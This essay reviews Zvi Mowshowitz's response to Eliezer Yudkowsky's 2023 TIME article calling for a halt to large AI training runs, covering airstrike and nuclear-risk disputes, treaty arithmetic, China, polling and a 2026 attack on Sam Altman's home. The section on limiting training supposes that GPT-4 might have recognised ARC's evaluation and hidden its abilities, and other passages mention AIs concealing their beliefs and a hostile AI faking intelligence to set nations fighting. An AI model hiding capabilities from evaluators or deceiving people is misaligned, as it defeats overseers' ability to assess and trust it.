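# Zvi Mowshowitz's response to Eliezer Yudkowsky's TIME article on shutting down AI

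## The pause letter and the TIME article, March 2023

On 29 March 2023, TIME published an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky that called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to the training of large AI systems. Yudkowsky expected such systems to kill everyone on Earth, and he wanted governments to enforce the halt by bombing datacenters if necessary. The article angered many people. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, whom most readers call Zvi, wrote one of the longer responses. He denied that the article was a call for violence, conditionally supported its core proposal, and said he would have written it differently.

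Yudkowsky is a decision theorist who leads research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to TIME's short profile, *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he has worked since 2001 on alignment, roughly the problem of getting a very capable AI to want what its makers want, and many people regard him as a founder of the field. Zvi writes a newsletter, Don't Worry About the Vase, and had earlier written a good deal about Covid. By his own account, he had been writing about AI for less than two months.

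OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 on 14 March and, less than two weeks later, added plug-ins, which let the model use other software and reach the internet. Meta's language model Llama had also leaked. Platformer reported in *The AI industry really should slow down a little* that someone soon had Llama running on a laptop, and that technology companies were cutting their AI ethics teams.

### The pause letter

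The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, responded with an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, though work on existing systems could continue. Training is the computation that turns a mass of data into a working model. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to cover all the key actors. If the labs did not pause quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared, independently audited safety rules that would make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also asked policymakers for measures including new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, and liability for harm.

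Fortune (2023) pointed out that the letter didn't explain how anyone would verify a pause. The letter also didn't define "more powerful than GPT-4". The institute suggested a definition two days later in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). It said that most researchers treat the total computation in a training run as a good proxy for the power of the resulting model, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold. A legal limit of this kind is called a compute cap.

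The institute's page dates the letter 22 March, but DW's *Tech experts call for 6-month pause on AI development* (2023) says it was published on Wednesday 29 March. Timestamps support the later date. TIME's news story, Perrigo's *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes* (2023), went up at 04:01 UTC that day, and a forum link to the letter, Stein-Perlman's *FLI open letter* (2023), is timestamped 04:04. The institute had circulated the text under embargo, and its FAQ admitted that the letter reached social media too early, when pranksters could still add false names. So 22 March is probably the date of the embargoed text. Reuters' *Elon Musk and others urge AI pause, citing 'risks to society'* (2023) reported more than 1,000 signatures on the day of release. The institute's page now shows 31,810.

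Yudkowsky did not sign the letter. He granted that a six-month moratorium would be better than none, and said he respected the people who had signed, but he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. The signatories wrote about "human-competitive" AI, while he worried about the later stage when AI becomes smarter than people. He thought a lab might cross the critical line without noticing.

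Yudkowsky also thought six months was far too short. More than sixty years passed between the first proposals for artificial intelligence and GPT-4, and he guessed that making a superintelligence safe could take at least half as long, or thirty years. A superintelligence is an AI that outperforms humans at essentially every mental task, and "safe" here means only that it doesn't kill everybody.

### What Yudkowsky proposed

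The article ran in TIME under the headline "The Open Letter on AI Doesn't Go Far Enough", and MIRI (2023) reposted it on its site on 7 April. Much of it concerns why the first serious attempt to build a superintelligence has to succeed. When a bridge falls down, engineers normally find out why and build a better one, but if a superintelligence with the wrong goals kills everyone, nobody will be left to try again.

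This is a real argument, but it assumes that a badly made superintelligence would be lethal, which Yudkowsky asserts more than he argues. He reports that many researchers in the area expect everyone to die. He offers comparisons for humanity fighting a superintelligence, such as a ten-year-old playing chess against the program Stockfish, or the eleventh century fighting the twenty-first. He also describes one way an AI could act outside the computer. Some laboratories will make proteins from DNA sequences that customers email to them, so an AI could order the parts for artificial life.

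All of that concerns whether a hostile superintelligence would win. The article spends much less space on why it would be hostile, or so indifferent to people that it used their atoms for something else. Yudkowsky says that nobody knows how to make an AI care about us, and that any system that optimizes hard enough is dangerous. He may be right, but our not knowing how to instil concern for people doesn't show that an AI will lack it. The article also gives no argument that a smaller, survivable disaster wouldn't come first. Yudkowsky had written about these questions elsewhere for two decades, but readers who first encountered him in TIME had to take his answers on trust.

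Yudkowsky proposed stopping new large training runs indefinitely and everywhere, with no exception for governments or militaries. He considered one exemption, for AIs trained only to solve problems in biology and biotechnology, without text from the internet and never to the point where they talk or plan. He said he would drop it if it complicated matters. If the United States moved first, it would have to convince China that it was trying to prevent a common disaster and wasn't seeking an advantage.

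He also wanted all large GPU clusters shut down. These are groups of linked AI chips (graphics processing units) in datacenters, and the biggest models are trained on them. A cap on the computation used to train a model would then apply to everyone, and governments would lower it over the years because training algorithms keep getting more efficient. If a new method halved the computation needed for the same result, an unchanged cap would allow a model that previously required twice the legal limit.

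A shutdown would fail if the clusters reappeared abroad, so Yudkowsky asked for immediate multinational agreements. He also asked for every GPU sold to be tracked, presumably so that governments would know where new clusters were being built.

If intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, Yudkowsky wanted governments to fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium, and to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". In the next paragraph, he ranked preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear war. He wrote that diplomats should say explicitly that "allied nuclear countries are willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk of large training runs. Critics immediately focused on these two passages, and he published clarifications over the next two days.

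The article is thin as a policy document. Yudkowsky didn't say what the cap should be or how big a cluster must be to count as large. He mentioned no measures between tracking chips and bombing a building, such as inspections or sanctions. That is normal for an opinion piece, but it means that anyone who endorses "the proposal" has to fill in many of the details. He also assumed without argument that governments should limit the training of AI and not its use. Zvi was arguing for that choice around the same time.

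### Zvi on the pause letter

The TIME article was already out when Zvi published *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*. He addressed the letter first because he wanted to say something quickly, and promised to discuss Yudkowsky's article soon.

Zvi favored the letter on balance, though he didn't think a pause would slow AI much. Had the labs complied, OpenAI would have stopped any training of GPT-5, and Google and Anthropic might have stopped something similar. They would all have kept collecting data, fine-tuning their models and improving their techniques. The idle chips would have been used for GPT-4, and GPT-5 would have arrived six months late with almost six months of extra progress. Zvi wasn't sure that waiting would be a strategic mistake for a lab. For the same reason, he had little patience with opponents who predicted that a pause would do terrible damage to progress.

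Mowshowitz was not very worried about GPT-5. He thought it unlikely that AI was that close to posing an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's future. He valued a pause as practice in coordination. He thought the biggest barrier to coordination is often that nobody has faith in the others, and that labs that had stopped together once would have some reason to think they could do it again. He wanted to begin while it still looked too early, because he thought it would be too late by the time it no longer did. His precedent was the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists who had halted experiments with recombinant DNA agreed on rules for resuming them. He also noted that OpenAI itself expected to need much more coordination soon, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that coordination is impossible even in theory.

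Zvi conceded that an effective government ban would have very serious downsides and might look like a dystopia. He set this objection aside for the six-month pause because nobody was suggesting that the state enforce it. But the letter, which he had reproduced in full, does ask governments to step in if the labs fail to act. Zvi himself saw little chance of a pause, and if labs were unlikely to agree to one, government intervention was part of what he was supporting. He should have given its downsides more attention.

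Zvi's chief complaint was that the letter mixes very different worries, moving within a few lines from propaganda and lost jobs to the loss of control over civilization. He assumed this was deliberate, since a pause in training was the one readily available step that might lay the groundwork for addressing either kind. He objected to the resulting standard of proof, under which developers should build powerful AI only once they are confident that its effects will be positive. Nobody could show that in advance for a technology that will disrupt many jobs, so the standard is close to a ban that no one has openly proposed.

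Zvi would have asked for certainty that a new system can be contained and poses no existential risk, and for public risk assessments before deployment. He thought people who wanted a full halt should say so, and he credited Yudkowsky for doing so.

The mixture also won the letter few allies. The linguist Emily Bender, whose paper on the dangers of language models comes first in the letter's references, attacked the letter for its sponsor's interest in the far future. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan complained that it passed over existing harms in favor of speculative ones. Within two days, Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported that four experts had voiced concern about the letter, which cited their work.

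Another computer scientist, Scott Aaronson, asked when anyone would know that it was safe to resume. Zvi replied that he would want highly robust checks showing that systems were nowhere near the dangerous thresholds, but that he didn't require mathematical proof. His condition for resuming is therefore based on evidence, while the letter specifies a minimum number of months and Yudkowsky gives no end date.

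### Why limit training?

Zvi thought that if a model like GPT-5 did turn out to be dangerous, the danger would come mostly from the plug-ins and other scaffolding people attached to it afterwards, not from anything the model did during training. He still defended restricting training, because he saw little hope of restricting anything else.

Training a very large model is slow and expensive, and it requires expertise, good data and a lot of specialized equipment. Zvi counted at most four organizations that could train anything beyond GPT-4 in the following six months, and the Future of Life Institute also wrote of a very small pool of actors. Four organizations can negotiate with one another, and a government can, in principle, find a building full of chips.

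A training run produces a file of numbers, and using that file takes far less hardware than making it did. According to Akhil (2023) in the *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, Llama was on the file-sharing network BitTorrent within days of its release. Zvi saw almost no hope of controlling what people build on a model once its file is circulating like this. The prospects were better for GPT-4, because OpenAI kept the file and sold access to the model, but he wasn't optimistic there either. Plug-ins are hard to define in a rule, and a user with access to the model and a few Python scripts can improvise most of what a plug-in does.

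Zvi didn't think testing models before release removed the need to limit what labs train. OpenAI had asked the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, to examine GPT-4 for signs that it might pose an existential threat. Zvi was glad of the exercise but regarded it as a practice run. ARC tested a version substantially weaker than the final one, and OpenAI added plug-ins after the test. ARC also put far less effort into getting the model to act on its own than Zvi would expect from the public within a week of release. He added that if GPT-4 had been dangerous enough for ARC's tests to catch, training it would already have been unsafe, and the model might have recognized the test and hidden its abilities. He still thought better tests were worth having, and they would cost a tiny fraction of what training costs.

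He saw international politics as another reason for this view, because a rule about any later stage would have to bind many more people and would be easier for China or anyone else to ignore.

This argument gives good reason to think that training is easier to control than whatever follows it, but training could still be very hard to control. Controlling training also does nothing about models that already exist. And the argument depends on dangerous training runs staying large. If better algorithms shrink them, more than four organizations will be able to do one, and training will be harder to control. Yudkowsky's falling cap is meant to address this problem.

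Zvi also accepted that a long pause could create what people in the field call a hardware overhang. Chips keep improving and accumulating during the pause, so whoever resumes training can make a sudden large jump in capability, which is the hardest kind to prepare for. He thought six months was too short for this to matter much. It matters much more for a halt with no end date. Yudkowsky proposed shutting down the existing clusters and tracking every chip sold, but he set no limit on chip production.

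## The dispute over airstrikes and nuclear risk, spring 2023

Zvi spent much of his response on people who said Yudkowsky had called for violence or wanted to use nuclear weapons. Other critics read the article more carefully and objected that a threat of airstrikes wouldn't work.

### Was it a call for violence?

According to Zvi, Mike Solana, who runs the technology newsletter Pirate Wires, said that the people warning about AI were going to get someone killed. Solana also said that they couldn't believe their own warnings, because anyone who did would go out and kill a great many people.

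Zvi mocked Solana for saying both things. The two claims are more compatible than Zvi allows, since an insincere speaker can still persuade a listener to do something terrible. But the argument about sincerity is still bad, because someone can expect AI to kill everyone and also think murder is wrong, or that murdering an engineer wouldn't help. Solana's prediction is a separate matter that nothing written in 2023 could settle.

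Zvi argued that a "call for violence" ordinarily means a call for unlawful acts that no state has sanctioned, for starting a war, or for some other specific and imminent attack. He urged everyone not to commit violence over AI and was confident that Yudkowsky agreed. He did want laws against dangerous AI, and governments enforce laws with guns. But if that made him an advocate of violence, he argued, so was anyone who wanted the state to collect taxes. He also agreed with several other commentators that stretching the word "violence" this far would make it useless for condemning real attacks.

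Yudkowsky defended himself similarly on Twitter, but said more about the harm his treaty could do. He said that George Orwell and Robert Heinlein had taught him to admit in his writing that politics rests on force. Orwell thought euphemisms helped brutal policies win support by hiding the harm they did. Heinlein thought it undignified for unarmed citizens to feel morally superior to the police and soldiers who defended their laws. Yudkowsky therefore said openly that an effective treaty may mean sanctions that starve families, or a war. Critics were welcome to argue that his treaty wasn't worth that harm, but he thought they were instead punishing him for stating it.

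Yudkowsky had drawn this distinction more than six weeks before the article. On 10 February, he wrote that by "violence" he meant individuals initiating force. In the same clarification, he supported, in principle, military force against laboratories that work on superpathogens, and said he would back a treaty banning large AI training runs.

The economist Tyler Cowen took Yudkowsky's directness as a sign that he wasn't so intelligent, and suggested that people rethink what intelligence is and what it is good for. Zvi took up the suggestion, replying that if high intelligence means hiding your true beliefs, Cowen should consider what highly intelligent AIs might do. That is a fair point about deceptive AI, but neither remark helps anyone decide whether the treaty would do more good than harm.

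A German reader of the article raised a better objection, that lawful force is still violence. The reader argued that police shootings kill people just as criminal shootings do, and that if lawful force didn't count as violence, neither would the American bombing of Vietnam. This reader liked Yudkowsky's frankness and thought anyone who wants an effective treaty should admit to supporting violence as a last resort.

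The objection is right about the word "violence", and Zvi doesn't really deny it, since he writes that governments have to be willing to use violence to enforce their rules. But the set phrase "call for violence" has a narrower meaning. A politician who promises longer prison sentences is asking for force against people who resist arrest, and nobody reports this as a call for violence.

### Countries outside the agreement

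Zvi's comparison with law enforcement fits a country that signs the treaty and then cheats, but the sentence in TIME is about a country outside the agreement. Such a country has broken no promise, and bombing it would ordinarily be an act of war.

This is awkward for Zvi because his own definition of a call for violence includes a call to start a war. State approval doesn't clear the article of that charge, since governments approve of their own wars. The article is cleared because Yudkowsky made the airstrike conditional. He wanted governments to be willing to attack if a certain thing happened, and he hoped their willingness would prevent it. That answers people who said he wanted bombing now, but it doesn't make the eventual attack routine policing.

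Zvi had another argument that does cover non-signatories. He thought it reasonable for a consensus of powerful nations to set rules that protect the human race, and to enforce them even under threat of retaliation. He may be right, but the claim that strong countries may do this to others without their consent needs more defense than he gave it. He also overstated his case when he wrote that treaties in general work through the threat of violence. As one critic pointed out, countries usually respond to a broken treaty by imposing economic sanctions or by no longer complying themselves.

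Yudkowsky conceded more than Zvi did. He agreed that most international agreements bind only the countries that sign them, and that an alliance announcing its intent to strike a non-signatory would be extraordinary, but he thought the danger justified it. He preferred this to a plan that required every country to join voluntarily, which he thought was impossible. He didn't expect governments to adopt either plan.

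He cited as a precedent Israel's 1981 bombing of Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor. He argued that without the raid, Iraq might well have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. A commenter under *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a forum copy of the article, replied that the raid was unlawful and that no treaty had authorized it. The commenter thought that Israel had been right to attack, but that an agreement authorizing such attacks in advance would be new and dangerous. Countries had signed no such agreement to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and those weapons spread less than many experts had feared.

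The reply is correct. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and Israel hadn't, so Israel's strike on Osirak was almost the reverse of an alliance enforcing its treaty against an outsider. The strike shows that a country can bomb a dangerous facility and that some people will later be glad it did, but it doesn't support Yudkowsky's claim that the force he proposed was lawful.

Yudkowsky later drew the distinction differently. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) argues that a state's force differs from ordinary violence because people can predict and avoid it. It comes from a short list of sources whose rules anyone can learn, and a person who pays his taxes can expect not to be shot. An announced policy of striking every illegal datacenter fits this description, even for a country that never signed anything. However, an aggressor's ultimatum can also be predictable and avoidable,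 and Yudkowsky grants that predictable force can be terribly unjust. The new test separates the airstrike from terrorism, which was his main purpose, but it doesn't settle whether the alliance would have any right to order the strike.

### Did it propose nuclear strikes?

According to Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*, Yudkowsky wanted the world to bomb GPU clusters and "threaten to nuke countries that won't stop researching the new technology".

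The headline is defensible, since Yudkowsky had ranked extinction by AI as worse than nuclear war. But he never proposed threatening anyone with a nuclear attack. Vice reprinted the two disputed passages, so its readers could see that the airstrikes would target datacenters and that a nuclear exchange was a risk he wanted the allies to accept.

On Twitter, Yudkowsky described a country outside the agreement that threatens nuclear retaliation against anyone who interferes as it builds a datacenter that might kill everyone on Earth. He said the allies should destroy the datacenter anyway, using conventional weapons, and that if a nuclear exchange followed, the other country would have begun it. He still supported the taboo against being the first side in a conflict to use nuclear weapons.

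Zvi said more bluntly that Yudkowsky had never called for any use of nuclear weapons, and that people who said he had were misreading him, exaggerating, lying, or repeating a garbled version from someone else. In Zvi's paraphrase, Yudkowsky's position was that you don't give up when a country announces that it is building an AI you expect to kill everyone and adds that it has nuclear weapons.

Zvi is right about the text, but an honest reader could misread it more easily than Yudkowsky suggested. The article ranks preventing extinction above preventing nuclear war in the same sentence that it accepts some risk of nuclear war, and it doesn't say who would fire first. One sympathetic reader, who reposted Yudkowsky's clarifications, thought some members of his own online community had misunderstood the passage without any prompting.

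Nuclear weapons also matter more to the plan than Zvi's denial suggests. Yudkowsky wrote of "allied nuclear countries", and their weapons are presumably one reason a nuclear-armed holdout would hesitate to retaliate. His later *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* makes this fairly clear. In its example, North Korea, which he credits with about 50 nuclear bombs, steals chips and builds an unmonitored datacenter, and the United States and China warn that they will destroy it with conventional weapons. He doubts that North Korea would respond with a nuclear strike, because that would end badly for North Korea. The United States and China use no nuclear weapons in this example, but North Korea would have less to fear from retaliating if they had none.

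In the same essay, Yudkowsky complains that opponents made up quotations in which he called for "bombing datacenters" or "nuking datacenters". His complaint about "nuking" is fair. "Bombing" is close to what he wrote, since an airstrike on a datacenter is a bombing, and Zvi also described the proposal as a willingness to bomb a datacenter. But the made-up quotation leaves out the treaty and the fact that he called for a willingness to strike, so it turns a conditional threat into a plan of attack.

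Vice had a stronger argument about the consequences. It argued that an American airstrike on a Chinese datacenter, or a Chinese one on an American datacenter, would start a war. Yudkowsky would answer that both countries should be in the alliance. But neither had joined one, and if either stayed out, the alliance would be threatening a country that could hit back very hard.

### Would the threat have worked?

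A critic from the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good, tested the threat by reversing the roles. In the critic's scenario, Xi Jinping decides that AI is about to destroy humanity. He gives the United States six months to dismantle OpenAI and ban AI research, after which China will bomb datacenters in Silicon Valley.

The critic put the chance that the United States would comply below 1%. The Americans would suspect a bluff, and giving in would invite more ultimatums from China and every other country that saw this one succeed. They would more likely speed up their AI research and move the datacenters somewhere safe from bombs. When the six months ran out, China would have to back down or start a war that might turn nuclear. The critic knew Yudkowsky had proposed a treaty among many nations, with force as a last resort, but thought a nuclear-armed country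 that refused to join would put the treaty's members in China's position.

Yudkowsky had argued on Twitter that the allies should announce their threat well in advance. If Britain, the United States and China came to believe that a large GPU cluster in Russia might kill everyone, they might destroy it even if they were certain of nuclear retaliation. The danger is that Russia expects them to back down, builds the cluster, and finds out too late that they meant it. A clear warning makes this less likely, even if the allies are wrong about AI. Yudkowsky blamed both world wars on a lack of such clarity, which is a very simple account of their causes.

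Zvi agreed that a country willing to bomb a Russian datacenter is much safer if it specifies what would trigger the attack. He wrote that the purpose of the threat is to stop anyone from building the datacenter, and compared it to society's willingness to shoot bank robbers so that people don't try to rob banks.

These arguments mostly address different questions. Yudkowsky and Zvi make a good case that allies who really would attack should say so. The critic doubted that the other side would believe them or give in, and stating a threat clearly doesn't alone make it credible. The bank robber analogy doesn't help much here, because the robber is far weaker than the police and can't destroy their city in return. It fits a small country without nuclear weapons better than it fits Russia.

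The critic's reversed ultimatum is also flawed, because in it China orders the United States to stop without offering to stop itself. The countries in Yudkowsky's coalition would be shutting down their own clusters, so a holdout would have less reason to suspect a grab for advantage or to expect unrelated demands next. The 1% estimate is probably too low for such a coalition, though no one knows by how much.

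A reader from outside the United States asked supporters of the article whether they would support bombing an American datacenter if China and Russia accepted the ban and America refused. Some said yes, including one American. Their consistency is admirable, but the critic's estimate was about how the American government would respond, which these supporters don't decide.

The critic allowed that the proposal might make sense for someone as sure of doom as Yudkowsky. This concedes too much, because the case for the threat depends on how much it would lower the risk from AI compared with how much it would raise the risk of nuclear war. If the holdout country would build its cluster regardless, threatening it is a bad idea however sure of doom you are.

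The critic was more persuasive about the alternatives. A world that feared AI enough to risk nuclear war could spend trillions of dollars on alignment research. It could respond to a holdout with sanctions, or by cutting off its internet access and chip supply. Cutting off chips looks the most promising, given how many a large cluster needs. But that would not stop a country that made its own chips or had stockpiled them, and other countries would still have to decide whether to use airstrikes against it.

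Zvi's summary of the article includes limits on the manufacture and export of GPUs, which Yudkowsky hadn't asked for. Zvi seems to have filled this gap without noticing. His version is better, since it gives the allies something to try before resorting to airstrikes.

Another problem is that intelligence can be wrong, and Yudkowsky's article makes what "intelligence says" the trigger for an airstrike. The critic imagined a hostile AI faking evidence of a hidden cluster in a nuclear-armed country to get humans to fight one another. That scenario requires a dangerous AI to exist already, despite the ban, but governments can make such mistakes without an AI, as they did over Iraq's supposed weapons before the 2003 invasion.

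### Solana's prediction

Three years later, a 20-year-old Texan allegedly tried to kill Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Authorities say that at about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026 he threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco, setting a gate on fire, and then threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters. Nobody was hurt. According to a federal complaint described in OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged* (2026), he had written about AI's risk to humanity and "our impending extinction".

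AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026) reported in May that the man had pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson and also faced federal charges. His public defender said that the man had been in a mental health crisis and that prosecutors had overcharged him, according to AP's *Attorney says suspect in attack on OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). On 8 July, a judge set a date for the preliminary hearing, ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported.

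The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) reported that some people in Silicon Valley had accused AI's critics of inspiring political violence. The NonZero Newsletter quoted Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, as saying that the ideas of "the Doomers" have consequences. In *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?*, Shapira debated the TIME article with John Alioto, an AI engineer who argued that its wording was violent rhetoric and had helped create the moment. Shapira disagreed.

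If the allegations are true, Solana's prediction was uncomfortably close to what happened. But the allegations don't connect the attack to the passage about airstrikes, and one man's firebombing is nothing like enforcing the treaty Yudkowsky described. At most, the case suggests that talk of extinction can contribute to violence by an unstable person. Almost any public warning that AI might kill everyone could do the same, even if it never mentioned force.

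Yudkowsky's essay, which he wrote after the attack, also answers Solana's charge of insincerity, and does so better than Zvi did in 2023. He argues that no private attack could prevent extinction. If one executive quit, the company would replace him, and if one company collapsed, its rivals would buy the chips. Shutting down 5% of AI research would delay extinction slightly and save nobody. However certain you are that your child has cancer, he writes, killing puppies won't cure it. So someone can believe the warning and still have no reason to attack anyone, even leaving aside that it would be immoral.

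In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, Zvi condemned the attack as immoral and useless. He made an exception for the force that a state needs to enforce its laws, and he complained that people had attacked the TIME article in bad faith by treating a call for government rules as a threat. But he also told a few activists to stop calling AI developers evil or murderers, and to stop saying that the labs had brought this on themselves, even if they believed it. In his view they could still say that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence, because that is a claim about cause and effect. Zvi had mostly ridiculed Solana three years earlier, but he now accepted that careless wording can raise the risk of violence, which was much of Solana's argument.

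Zvi also predicted that over several years most violence connected with AI would have nothing to do with fears of extinction. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) described one such case that had already occurred in *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels*. Earlier in April, someone had fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis city councilman who supported a datacenter project, and had left a note reading "no data centers".

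## What Zvi endorsed and what he would have done differently

Zvi wrote that Yudkowsky was "making the only known sane proposal there is to be made" if he was right about the physical world and the dangers of further large training runs. Zvi was less certain than Yudkowsky, but he still strongly endorsed slowing or stopping very large training runs, and he wanted enforceable international agreements to limit their size as widely as possible.

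But he didn't think such limits were the only path with a substantial chance of human survival, so he wasn't sure he would put his own effort there. He also thought many people shouldn't support the proposal as stated, including those who didn't expect human-level AI soon, weren't worried about it, or couldn't see how the proposal would help. He wanted people to act on their own beliefs about the risk.

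The first verdict is too strong. Someone could agree with Yudkowsky about every danger of AI and still expect his treaty to collapse, or to start a war without stopping anyone from building advanced AI, because the outcome depends on how governments behave.

Zvi saw hope that governments could enforce an agreement "without much likelihood of needing to actually bomb anything", and without turning America or the world into a dystopia. In his earlier post on the pause letter, he had conceded that an effective ban might look like a dystopia. He didn't explain the change, though much of his case depends on it.

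### How his view of the risk differed

Zvi shared most of Yudkowsky's concerns and thought most of his individual arguments about the physical world were correct. Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that extinction was "the obvious thing that would happen" if someone built a superhuman AI under anything like current conditions. Zvi called extinction a substantial probability and gave no number.

Much of Mowshowitz's hope was that nobody would build a superintelligence soon, because doing so might be harder than people thought. If somebody did, he expected that by default it would wipe out humanity and everything of value from Earth, even if researchers first solved some problems that seemed impossible. He was less confident of this than Yudkowsky, but he found it hard to imagine a good ending.

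So they disagreed largely about how much time was left. Someone who expects to have decades can try other things first and has less reason to risk war now, so Zvi put more limits on what he would sacrifice for a shutdown. His position was also more likely to change than Yudkowsky's, because rapid progress in AI would remove much of his hope.

One commenter under Zvi's post thought he had conceded far too much by writing that the details of Yudkowsky's DNA scenario didn't matter to the argument. The commenter replied that they mattered a great deal, because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns and an AI would run short of computing power, money, robots and data. For example, the commenter argued, even a superintelligence could only guess whether aspirin or Tylenol works better for mild pain if nobody had good data on it. Another reader added that cryptographers design ciphers to resist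 any adversary, however intelligent.

These are good examples of problems that intelligence alone can't solve, but they don't show that overpowering humanity is one of them. The first commenter had a better point in complaining that nobody had evidence such an AI would be hostile. But they also thought governments shouldn't act until something had gone dramatically wrong, which is sensible only if the first disaster is survivable.

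### A worked example

Neither Yudkowsky in TIME nor Zvi in his response calculated how high the risk would have to be for the treaty to be worth it, so the numbers below are invented for illustration. They count only people now alive.

Let *p* be the chance that AI kills everyone if there is no treaty. Suppose the treaty halves that chance but adds a 5% chance of a war that kills 60% of people. On average, the treaty saves 0.5 × *p* of the population from AI and loses 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03, or 3%, to war. It saves lives on balance only if *p* is above 0.03 ÷ 0.5, which is 6%.

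If the treaty removes less of the risk, the threshold rises:

| Share of the extinction risk the treaty removes | The treaty saves lives if *p* is above |
|---|---|
| 50% | 6% |
| 25% | 12% |
| 10% | 30% |
| 5% | 60% |
| 3% | 100% |

In the last row, someone certain of extinction still only breaks even. The dispute is therefore about both how dangerous AI is and how well the treaty would work.

A commenter on a forum copy of the TIME article judged the plan only by the chance of doom. They thought it made sense for someone who put that chance above 99%, but was "absolutely insane" for anyone who, like them, put it below 20%. With the numbers above, the plan isn't insane at a 20% risk, because a treaty that halves that risk would save 10% of the population on average and lose 3%.

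But the commenter was imagining that the United States actually bombs Chinese datacenters. If that made war certain, the average loss would be 60% of the population, and no treaty could make up for it at a 20% risk. A treaty that halves that risk breaks even at about a 17% chance of war. The commenter and Zvi may therefore have disagreed mainly about whether the bombing would happen. If Zvi was right that it probably wouldn't, even a 5% chance of war may be too high. At 1%, the threshold in the first row falls to 1.2%.

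The example also leaves out future generations. Anyone who counts them should accept the treaty at a lower *p*, because extinction would prevent them from being born, while a war with survivors might not. The example also ignores the benefits of the AI that nobody would build, which Zvi called highly valuable. Counting those benefits would raise the required *p*.

### Would China agree?

A treaty without China would remove much less of the risk. Zvi was far more optimistic about a deal with China than most people he talked to. He thought a deal would serve the interests of both the country and the Communist Party. He found it odd to assume that China would wreck the agreement if America was willing to make a sacrifice for humanity.

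A Chinese commenter under his post rejected this, writing that China's intellectuals didn't consider AI safety a real issue. The commenter couldn't recall any Chinese researcher who had said that AI would kill everyone by default, and wrote that China's intellectuals took that idea about as seriously as Zvi's readers took the Christian rapture. The commenter thought that because the United States had restricted chip exports to China, Beijing would see any treaty as an attempt to stop China from overtaking the United States, and would accept only one that let China reach transformative AI first.

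Yudkowsky replied that nobody in the United States had cared three years earlier either. He thought the danger was real and becoming easier to see, so people in China could recognize it as people in the West had. He acknowledged that the Chinese government might never recognize it, but he saw no reason yet to believe it wouldn't.

If Yudkowsky is right about the danger, this is a good answer to the claim that China will never believe in it, but not to the point about chips. A Chinese official could accept that AI is dangerous and still suspect that America wants a treaty to protect its lead.

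Zvi's condition that America also make a sacrifice helps more here. The leading labs in 2023 were American, so America would have given up more at first in a worldwide halt. Even a Chinese government that didn't believe AI could cause human extinction might have liked to see its rival stop. But the halt would also have kept China in second place, and a government that didn't fear AI would have had little reason to obey the treaty once it saw a chance to get ahead.

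### The 46% poll

Zvi also argued that many Americans already had a reason to want a slowdown. He cited a recent poll in which 46% of them, and 60% of adults under 30, were at least somewhat concerned that AI could end human life on Earth. He thought common sense suggested doing less of anything you were even somewhat concerned would end human life.

The 46% comes from YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), a survey of 20,810 American adults on 3 April, in which 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. Respondents had just answered a question about the pause letter that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity", which might have pushed the number up. YouGov therefore repeated the poll a few days later with 1,000 adult citizens, moved the pause question later, and also asked about eight other possible causes of extinction. It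 got 46% again, and 60% among adults under 30.

So the order of the questions probably doesn't explain the result, but it is hard to know how concerned people really were. In the repeat poll, 66% were at least somewhat concerned that nuclear weapons would end humanity, and 25% that an alien invasion would. Only 43% were concerned about human extinction when YouGov named no cause, although extinction from any cause should be at least as worrying as extinction by AI alone. When Rethink Priorities polled Americans on 14 April, 72% worried little or not at all about the negative effects of AI.

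Concern hadn't risen two years later. YouGov (2025) found 43% at least somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race in June 2025, up from 37% that March. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported 73% in September 2026, but its question was whether future AI could threaten human survival, which is easier to say yes to. Concern probably also rose somewhat, at least on the left. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%.

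Polls partly support Zvi's step from concern to action. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, which is closer to Zvi's position than to Yudkowsky's.

But few of them treat it as urgent. Jain (2026) reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% of registered voters thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct. Only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues.

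### The wording of the article

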